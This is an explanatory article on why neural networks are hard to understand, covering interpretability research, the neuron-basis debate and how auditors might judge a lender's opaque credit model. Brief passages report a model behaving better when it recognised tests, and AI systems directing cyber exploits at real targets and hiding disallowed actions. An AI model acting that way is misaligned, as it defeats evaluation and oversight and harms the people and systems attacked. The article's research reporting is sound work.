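# Why machine-learning systems are not fully understood, and how to judge and audit their decisions

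## What a trained model is and what it means to understand one

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, employers use them to sort CVs, and some courts consult software that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. The people who build a model can usually describe how they built it and measure how often its outputs are right, but they often cannot say how it reached a particular output. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that even computer scientists struggle to say why a given input leads to a given output, or why some models do so well on data they were not trained on.

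The gap matters most when a decision is high-stakes, meaning that a mistake could deprive someone of a home, a job or their liberty and would be hard to put right. Unlike a bad film recommendation, which wastes an evening, a wrongly refused mortgage can set the applicant back years, and they may never find out that anything went wrong.

### How training produces a model

Training starts with examples. For a lender, each example is a past loan, with facts about the borrower (the input variables) and a label that records whether the borrower repaid. Developers choose a measure of error and a formula that contains adjustable numbers, called parameters. A learning algorithm repeatedly changes the parameters to reduce the error.

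Suppose a lender uses two input variables, yearly income in units of $100,000 and the number of payments missed in the past two years. (All the figures are invented.) The formula is:

score = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × missed payments

The score should be near 1 for people who repay and near 0 for people who do not. Early in training, the parameters b, w₁ and w₂ are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3. One past borrower earned $60,000, missed one payment and repaid the loan, so the label is 1. The formula gives a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.5. A common error measure is the square of the difference between label and score, here (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25.

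The most common learning algorithms use gradient descent, which moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. With squared error, each move is twice the shortfall, times the value the parameter multiplies, times a step size the developers set beforehand. With a step size of 0.1, b rises by 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, w₁ rises by 0.06 and w₂ by 0.1. The new parameters are 0.6, 0.56 and −0.2. The same borrower now scores 0.736, and the squared error drops to about 0.07. A borrower who defaulted would move the parameters the other way. The algorithm repeats this process many times over thousands of loans, until the average error stops falling. The developers then try the model on a test set of loans they kept out of training. If the model does badly, they adjust the settings and train again, as Stein and Raidl (2026) describe in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity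 in Machine Learning*.

### A score that anyone can check

Say that training ends with the parameters 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2, and that the lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. A woman applies who earns $40,000 and has missed two payments:

- starting value: 0.5
- income: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2
- missed payments: −0.2 × 2 = −0.4
- score: 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the lender refuses

The calculation uses only her income and her missed payments, and anyone can repeat it by hand. Her two missed payments lowered her score by 0.4. She would have scored exactly 0.5 and got the loan with either one fewer missed payment or an income of $80,000.

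The formula shows exactly how the inputs became the output, but not whether the refusal was a good decision. It does not explain why missed payments are associated with default or show whether the past borrowers resembled her. Larger models have no comparable account of how they produce an output that a person can follow.

### From three parameters to trillions

A neural network combines many such formulas. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function, which works as a kind of threshold. The output, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. They stay fixed once training ends, while the activations differ for every applicant.

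A neuron might take the number of missed payments, subtract twice the income (in the same units as before), and output zero if the result is negative. For the woman above, the activation is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. For someone who earns $100,000 and has also missed two payments, it is 2 − 2 = 0. If the final score falls as this activation rises, the missed payments lower her score through this neuron but not the richer borrower's, so the effect of a missed payment now depends on income. A reader can still follow a single neuron like this. In a large network, though, most neurons take in the activations of other neurons rather than named quantities such as income, and no person chose the weights.

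A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. They measure its error by comparing each prediction with the token that actually came next, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding useful answers. To generate text, software turns the existing text into numbers, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

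The arithmetic is still mostly multiplication and addition, but the quantity of it is new. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language explainer *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, K3 uses about 104 billion of these parameters for each token, and one stored copy takes up about 5.56 terabytes.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "you're sort of growing it".

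### Knowing the training, the behaviour and the computation

Understanding a trained model can mean knowing how its developers trained it, how it behaves, or which internal computation produced a given output. People learn how it behaves by giving it inputs and recording the outputs. They may understand a model in one of these senses but not in another.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) illustrates the difference between knowing how a model was trained, how it behaves and how it computes its outputs. Anthropic trained its Claude models on text and did not equip them with a method for arithmetic, which is a fact about training. Given 36 + 59, the model outputs 95, which is a fact about behaviour. To learn about the computation, the researchers had to examine activity inside the network, where they found two parallel paths, one that roughly estimated the sum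 and one that determined its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the output. The model's explanation did not, although it sounded reasonable and the answer was correct.

The researchers' own account is also incomplete. Even on short prompts, their method captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. A person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand such mechanisms. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved much of its effort to safety research likely to produce useful results within 18 months.

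A model's behaviour alone can justify a good deal of trust in it. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of over 200 million proteins, and when researchers checked its predictions against data, a large share proved very accurate. Beisbart considers it fair to say that this record justifies believing the next prediction. That may be enough for a biologist who wants to know a protein's shape, but an applicant who wants to know why a lender turned her down needs more than evidence that the lender's model is usually accurate.

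Stein and Raidl call the failure to understand how the weights develop during training "learning opacity", and they point out that it affects even designers with full access to the process. One of their examples is grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. They trace part of the difficulty to small differences in the starting weights, which can grow into large differences later. A developer may therefore know every step of the training procedure and still not know why it produced this model rather than another.

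### Opacity, interpretability and explanation

Opacity is the lack of an adequate account of how a model produces its outputs, and what counts as adequate depends on the person and the purpose. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* quotes a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a process is opaque to a person at a particular time when that person does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. The three-parameter score, for example, is opaque to an applicant who has never seen it but clear to the loan officer who has it on a sheet of paper.

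Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, describes opaque systems as "inaccessible" and "incomprehensible". If the lender uses a short formula but keeps it secret, the system is only inaccessible, and a court order to disclose the formula could quickly fix that. A huge network would remain incomprehensible after the same order, because even the lender's own engineers cannot interpret its numbers.

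Organisations that deliberately keep their algorithms secret mainly argue that disclosure would let people game the system and would reveal trade secrets. New York City school officials have used both arguments to justify withholding details of the algorithm that assigns pupils to schools. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), the law professors Cofone and Strandburg argue that gaming is a serious threat only under narrow conditions. The criteria must be loose proxies for what the organisation wants to measure, and people must be able to improve their results on them easily without becoming better qualified. An applicant who starts paying on time after learning how much a missed payment lowers her credit score has not gamed the score, because she has become a better credit risk.

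Their case against trade secrecy is strongest when a public body commissions software, because the contract price already pays for the development. It is weaker for a private lender whose competitors could copy its work. But they argue that even such a lender could ordinarily disclose its error rates, the characteristics of its training data and the main design choices without handing over the product. The same information can be disclosed about technically opaque models, so their opacity is a poor reason for disclosing nothing.

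A reader's lack of training is a separate obstacle. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), drawing on the work of Jenna Burrell, notes that reading code is a specialist skill. An expert can often remove this obstacle with a patient explanation. But according to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), even people who are competent to understand a model in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights to examine. This is technical opacity, and neither disclosure nor training removes it. Reading K3's parameters at one per second would take nearly 90,000 years.

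Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs. The research field that tries to increase it has the same name. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations constructed after the fact. He considered the transparency of the whole model, its individual parts and the training algorithm. The credit score does well on all three: a person can work through the entire calculation, each parameter has a plain meaning, and the training procedure is simple.

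An explanation, in the dictionary sense, is a set of statements that makes something clear or gives the reasons for it. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a systematic review, finds no consensus on what explaining a decision should mean when machine learning supports it. It helps to distinguish explaining how a system works in general from explaining a single decision. Before anyone applies, a lender can offer only a general explanation ("we weigh income against missed payments"). After refusing an applicant, it can also try to say what counted in her case. If she asks why she was refused, a general description of the system does not answer her question.

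### The refused applicant and the auditor

Now suppose the lender replaces its short formula with a neural network that takes 200 input variables, and the network rejects the same woman's application. The lender can tell her that she scored 0.31 and needed 0.5. She complains, and an auditor investigates.

An audit is a structured examination of whether a system meets stated requirements. Birhane and colleagues, in *AI auditing* (2024), add that it must be independent and must serve accountability, so that its findings play some role in consequential judgements about the system. A team within the company can be independent if it is adequately separate from the engineers who built the system. Cofone and Strandburg recall that Amazon tested its own CV-screening model and found that it put women at a disadvantage. Whether that test was an audit under this definition depends on who ran it. Journalists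 and academics also audit systems from outside. ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias. Researchers who audited commercial facial analysis systems found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. According to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), this result exposed how such systems can encode racism and sexism.

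The requirements deserve as much scrutiny as the model. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audit standards for software that analyses DNA evidence, discusses "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. It cites research on New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An audit can satisfy that law and still assess bias incompletely. It also matters whether an auditor examines only the network or includes the loan officers who see its scores and can overrule them.

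Some systems are hard to audit because of how their owners run them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" for the design features and organisational processes that make an audit possible. If the lender kept no record of which version of the network scored the woman's application, even a skilled auditor cannot recover that information later. An audit also depends on the auditor's access to the system. Black-box access only lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs, while white-box access also lets the auditor inspect and alter the parameters and activations.

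The auditor in this case could ask four questions, and an answer to one does not supply an answer to the others.

- Is the model accurate? This concerns behaviour across many borrowers, and the auditor can study it by comparing past scores with repayments. A model can be right about most people and wrong about her.
- Does it discriminate? The auditor can compare approval and error rates between groups, or ask whether she would have had the same chance of a loan had her race or sex been different, which is the idea behind counterfactual fairness.
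- Why did it refuse this applicant? Here the auditor needs something about the computation itself, or at least a reliable way to find out which changes to her application would have reversed the result.
- Will it behave the same next year? The parameters stay fixed unless the lender retrains the network, but the applicants and the economy do not, and a score that tracked repayment in one year's loans may track it less well in the next.

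## Why access to every parameter does not explain a decision

Suppose the lender gives the auditor white-box access to the network that scored the refused applicant 0.31. The network passes her 200 input variables through two layers of 500 neurons each and turns the last activations into a score. It has 351,501 parameters (an invented figure, like the others for this lender). A laptop can repeat the calculation in a fraction of a second and get 0.31 again. The auditor has every number used to calculate the score and can confirm that the lender reported it correctly, but cannot say what about the application led to that score.

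### Parameters without names

A programmer who wants a conventional program to penalise missed payments writes a line of code to do it and usually gives the quantity a name. An auditor can read that line or ask the programmer about it. A neural network has no such line, because gradient descent set its parameters only to lower the error, regardless of whether a person could understand them. The auditor may find that a weight in the second layer is −0.083, but nobody at the lender can say what it is for.

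Some researchers would not call this opacity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can see the whole learning process. They know the network's design, the data, the error measure and the rule for updating the parameters, and they can record every weight and activation during training. The paper attributes the difficulty to complexity, meaning that these parts interact in ways that are hard to predict. The disagreement is largely about the word "opacity", since a process that anyone may inspect is still opaque if nobody can work out from inspecting it why it produced a given output.

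The three-parameter score used one formula for everybody, but the lender's network can apply different formulas to different applicants. If its neurons set negative totals to zero, every neuron at zero drops out of the calculation for this applicant, and the rest of the network reduces to a weighted sum of her 200 input variables plus a constant. That sum is exact, but it holds only for applicants who leave the same neurons at zero. If she earned $10,000 more, some neurons might switch on or off and a different sum would apply. A thousand neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, so the auditor cannot list the sums in advance.

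### Three internal features in two neurons

Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so an auditor cannot assume that each neuron stands for one thing. The most famous example, as the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons.

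For example, two neurons could represent three features: a recent default (A), a recent change of address (B) and self-employment (C). Suppose activations can be negative as well as positive, so that the two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Each feature moves the point one unit in its own direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. A moves it towards (1, 0), B towards (−0.5, 0.87) and C towards (−0.5, −0.87).

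A later part of the network reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by that feature's matching coordinate and adding the results. If only A is active, the activations are 1 and 0. The reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the readings for B and C are both 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. An activation function that sets negative values to zero then leaves 1 for A and 0 for B and C, which correctly shows that only A is active.

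| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for A, B, C | After cutting negatives to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B are active together, the network still recovers the right two features, but each at half strength. When all three are active, the pushes cancel, and a self-employed applicant who has just defaulted and moved looks the same as someone with none of these features. The scheme works well only if the features seldom occur together. A larger network, with hundreds of neurons, has room for a great many directions at nearly right angles to one another, so one active feature only slightly disturbs the readings of the others.

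The first neuron rises with a default and falls with either a move or self-employment, so an auditor can't describe it with a short label, and switching it off disturbs all three features. Researchers who accept the hypothesis therefore usually train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time.

### One network, several explanations

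The same activations can be broken down into features in more than one way. Activations of 0.5 and 0.87 could come from features A and B, each at strength 1. They could also come from A and B at 1.5 each and C at 0.5, because equal amounts of all three cancel. Researchers usually choose the explanation with the fewest active features, which is sensible, but the network may not actually use that few.

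Something similar happens in real networks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are models trained to imitate one layer of a network using learned features. Many of these features were copies of individual neurons. The rest varied with the random starting point of the transcoder's training. The paper also shows that changing this training can turn the remaining features into combinations of a few neurons, while the transcoder imitates the layer almost as accurately as before. An auditor who trained a transcoder twice could therefore get two partly different lists of features for the same network.

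A network's computation can also be explained in more than one way, depending on which parts are chosen for the explanation. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that carries out a particular computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits traced through neurons performed as well as equally sparse circuits made of autoencoder features. Explanations that use different parts can be compatible, and for many scientific purposes either would do. An auditor, however, needs to know whether they lead to the same reason for refusal. If one explanation of the lender's network mentioned unstable income and the other mentioned postcode, the auditor could not simply pick the more convenient one.

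The natural way to choose between explanations is to change something inside the network and watch the output. This helps, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, December 2025) lists "self-repair" as an obstacle. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate. The output then barely changes, so the disabled part looks less important than it was.

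### The dispute over single neurons

Cammarata argues that much of the field, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the phenomenon, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network reads the car back out of that combination of neurons, so the network was not storing it there. He also retrained the image network, InceptionV1, using later improvements in network design but the same size and training data. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the new version he finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, single neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than unrelated ones. If he is right, the example of three features in a plane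 illustrates something that networks could do but mostly do not.

In many current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is called a pole and may have its own function. Cammarata's best-known estimate, based on preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, is that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

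The 1.7% and 90% figures can't be compared directly, because the models and tools changed and one is a share of neurons while the other is a share of poles. Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on how many weak activations a rater includes and on what the rater regards as one thing. For example, the pole that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one function or several is partly a subjective judgment.

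Cammarata explains most neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The finished neuron looks arbitrary, although each step made sense. But someone who sees only the finished neuron could invent a plausible chain between almost any two triggers, so the explanation has to be checked against records of neurons during training. Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop this way, and that the pattern has held wherever he has looked.

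Several prominent researchers were unconvinced, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

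Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right. A researcher might be able to say what nine poles in ten do and still know very little about how millions of them work together.

Potts's objection was stronger in October than a month later, when Goodfire published measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons ("experts"). When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at every step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single kind of use, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron tested. Using only that description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy,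 which is easier than telling them from passages on a closely related subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

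These sparsity results come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for every token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so it needed to keep about 20 times as many. The three other families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, showed the same pattern less steeply.

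| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The Goodfire paper's figure also depends on which neurons are counted, because it leaves out a shared expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai finds that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, although a better way of ranking them lowers the share needed to 12%. These results show that "sparse" can still mean hundreds of thousands of active parts behind a single word. They don't test the claim that 90% of poles have one main function, which the group plans to examine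 next.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) found support for Cammarata in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A computation can therefore be spread over many neurons even when each one is fairly easy to interpret.

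By December 2026, the evidence made it hard to maintain that single neurons in language models are mostly uninterpretable. It did not yet show how much of a model's behavior the interpretable parts explain.

### What a named neuron explains

Imagine that the auditor's tools work perfectly and that every neuron in the last layer of the lender's network gets an accurate label. The refused applicant's score then breaks down as follows:

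- starting value: 0.60
- "many missed payments for this income": −0.18
- "short time at current address": −0.10
- "long record with one employer": +0.09
- several hundred weakly active neurons together: −0.10
- score: 0.31

This list is far more useful than 351,501 unlabelled numbers. The auditor can see that time at the address counted against the applicant, and can ask whether it serves as a proxy for race. But the auditor still cannot identify a single reason for the refusal. Without the penalty for missed payments, the applicant would have scored 0.49, under the threshold of 0.5. Removing only the address penalty, or only the effect of the weak neurons, would have left her at 0.41. Removing any two of the three would have got her the loan, and the labels give no grounds for choosing which pair to name in the refusal letter.

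The applicant can change facts about herself but can't remove a neuron, and each fact feeds many neurons. Having one fewer missed payment would lower the first penalty, but it might also shift dozens of the weakly active neurons in either direction. To find out whether it would have reversed the decision, the auditor has to run the altered application through the network.

Weak neurons can matter little on average and still decide an individual case. In Goodfire's experiment, the weakest activations made little difference to the error across a large amount of text. But another applicant's strongly active neurons might alone give her a score of 0.55, while the weak ones together subtract 0.10. She would then score 0.45, and the lender would refuse her. An explanation that left out the weak neurons would miss the reason for her refusal, even though it would be accurate for most applicants.

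Real labels are less reliable than the imaginary ones. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. In the lender's network, a neuron labelled "short time at current address" might also respond to postcodes that the labelling tool never tried.

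Labels are probably most useful for deciding what to test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training. The lender's auditor can use a label to choose which facts to vary first, then get the answer by varying them.

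### No agreed point at which to stop

Researchers have no agreed test for when an explanation of a network is complete, so even a careful auditor would not know when it was finished. One candidate is how closely a simplified version of the network reproduces the original. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that reduced the reproduction error, but they could not say how small the error needed to be or what a given error implied about the tool's uses. A perfect reproduction would settle the matter, but the team considered that highly unrealistic.

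Prediction is a more practical standard. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), argues that a theory proves its value in new situations, and proposes asking whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is more informative than simply reading the prompt. It suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safeguards and on patterns that a model must pick up from the prompt itself. By this standard, "the network counted her missed payments" is a weak explanation, since anyone who had read her application might have guessed it. An explanation that correctly predicted a refusal for a richer applicant with no missed payments would be stronger.

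Hilton's colleagues have a much more demanding aim. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) hopes to estimate from a model's mechanism how often it would fail catastrophically, even if nobody has ever seen it do so. By that standard, a full set of neuron labels could seem a very small beginning, which may partly explain why Hilton's percentage is so low. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a unified framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, but the field has not yet adopted a common standard.

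For the refused applicant, the right test of an explanation seems to be whether it predicts which changes to her application would have altered the result. She and the auditor need to know this, and an explanation can provide that information without describing most of the network.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest, has drawn a similar conclusion about its own work. The team had tried to reverse-engineer networks completely, recovering each one's whole procedure in terms a person can follow. In a December 2025 post, it said that progress had been disappointing and that anything near a complete account still felt far out of reach. Besides superposition and self-repair, the team pointed to the persistent error in second models such as sparse autoencoders. Newer systems also generate many rounds of text and call outside tools, which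 makes the procedure longer and more complicated. The team saw some progress on networks designed to be interpretable from the start, but no indication that they would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

The team now chooses tasks with a result it can check. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a pattern associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The result showed that the test score was misleading, but it did not explain any particular answer the model gave.

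The Google DeepMind team treats complete reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time and money. The team asks that this work, like any other approach, show its value on practical tasks.

The reasons Lindsey gives for the change at Anthropic in December 2026 have more to do with urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may miss more of what goes wrong. Claude and other systems had also directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators had to find out what led to each incident. Such work requires answers to specific questions within weeks or months.

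Both teams decided not to wait for a complete account before using partial ones. Neither decision shows that Cammarata is wrong. The Google DeepMind post appeared ten months before his essay, and Anthropic's fellows published their favourable results on neurons only ten days before Lindsey's announcement.

### The prospects for a theory

Even if every neuron in the lender's network had a label, that would not explain why training tends to find settings that work on people the network has never seen. Suppose the network learned from 50,000 past loans. With 351,501 adjustable numbers, it could probably reproduce every label in those records, including the mistaken ones. A great many parameter settings would do so equally well but disagree about new applicants. Classical learning theory gave clean guarantees for simple models. Simon and colleagues write that neural networks do better than such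 theories can guarantee or explain, and that developers still train them with methods found largely by trial and error.

They expect this to change, and think parts of a theory of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) are already taking shape. Mathematicians can fully solve some simplified cases, such as networks with many layers but no activation functions. The mathematics also becomes easier when a network's width or depth goes to infinity, much as physicists can describe a gas without following each molecule. Some simple empirical laws hold for large networks, including scaling laws, which predict how the error falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Theory also helps developers transfer settings that work in a small network to a large one. Networks with different designs and tasks also share some behaviour, which suggests common causes.

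The theory's proposed name is "learning mechanics". Its proponents compare it to physics and the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and they expect the two fields to support each other. Like much of physics, learning mechanics would mainly predict broad statistics and typical results. The lender might use it to predict how much the network's error would fall if it were trained on twice as many past loans, but it would not explain why the network refused this applicant.

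The theory's aim is modest enough to be compatible with the sensitivity to starting weights that Stein and Raidl describe. It can predict the error rate of networks trained in a certain way without predicting which network a particular run will produce. But the difference between runs may decide the applicant's outcome, because two runs could produce networks with the same error rate, one of which approves her while the other refuses her.

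Simon and colleagues concede that understanding of neural networks "remains primitive". They also expect their theory to fail in many small-scale or handcrafted cases, which may include a lender's network with a few hundred thousand parameters.

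## What test results can and cannot justify

An auditor can measure how often the lender's network is right without knowing why it refused an applicant. People rely on many things because of their track record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The lender could likewise argue that if its network has sorted thousands of past borrowers correctly, perhaps nobody needs to understand its 351,501 parameters.

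### The case for relying on a record

Philosophers call this position reliabilism, the view that a person has good grounds for a belief if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, even if the person cannot explain the process. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people generally already take this view of machine learning without saying so.

AlphaFold, the protein model Beisbart uses to introduce the question, is a strong example of what test results can justify. Part of its record comes from a competition held every two years, in which entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can train a model on the answers. The judges can compare predictions with measurements without knowing how the models work. AlphaFold won in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 did far better in 2020.

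*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends a version of the argument that Durán calls computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. To infer reliability, Durán requires, in addition to test scores, a sound connection to established science, including the knowledge of the experts who helped build the system, and scrutiny from people who try to replicate the results. He compares this with the microscope, which scientists trust partly because its makers used the laws of optics and partly because other trained observers can check what someone reports seeing.

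Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, agrees that opaque models can support reliable conclusions but thinks that a track record alone is not enough to justify relying on them. He calls reliance on the record alone "brute inductivism", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Eamon Duede. His main example is AlphaFold 3, which sometimes predicts a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Its developers reduced these errors but could not eliminate them, so they added checks. The system generates many candidate shapes and ranks them, partly by using rules from chemistry to penalize candidates whose atoms overlap. It then attaches a confidence score to each part of the top-ranked candidate, so biologists can see which parts to treat with caution. Rathkopf concludes that we should evaluate this whole procedure, and that people can build such a procedure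 only in fields they already know a good deal about.

A lender is in a much weaker position because credit has no rule like the one that atoms can't overlap. The lender can't tell a mistaken score of 0.31 from a correct one just by looking at it.

As a further safeguard, scientists can use other means, such as an experiment, to justify an idea that an opaque model suggests. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) considers this essential to understanding how scientists use such models. The lender cannot justify a refusal this way, because an applicant who is refused the loan has no chance to repay it.

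### Conditions for a useful test

A model's test record gives reason to trust its next output only if the test cases resemble the ones it will handle in use, there are enough of them, and somebody knows the correct answers independently of the model. The system also has to behave in use as it did in the test.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a test score is an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy on future cases from the same population. It carries no theoretical guarantee for any other population. For example, a model that learned to recognise COVID-19 from its early symptoms would have become less accurate as the virus mutated and those symptoms lost their predictive value.

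The differences between places can be just as large. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, puts the combined AUC of breast-screening software at about 0.89. AUC is the chance that the software rates a random scan with cancer as more suspicious than a random scan without it, so guessing would score 0.5. But the likely range for a new screening programme is 0.73 to 0.96, so the review concludes that a programme cannot adopt the combined figure without testing the software locally.

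The lender's worst problem is probably that it has correct answers only for the people it approved, because it doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. If its previous scoring system turned away nearly everyone with two missed payments, the test set will contain very few such people, and those few probably had something else in their favour. The network could do very well on this test and still be badly wrong about the refused applicant. A lender can fill the gap by approving a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, although it will lose money on some of them.

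Sometimes the recorded outcomes used to test a system measure something other than what the system is meant to judge. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes research by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on a health tool that covered roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. The tool was meant to identify patients who needed extra care, but it used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. Black patients face more barriers to care, so their care tends to cost less. They made up 17.7% of the patients the tool selected for extra help, and correcting the bias would have raised that share to 46.5%. The tool could still have appeared accurate when tested against actual costs.

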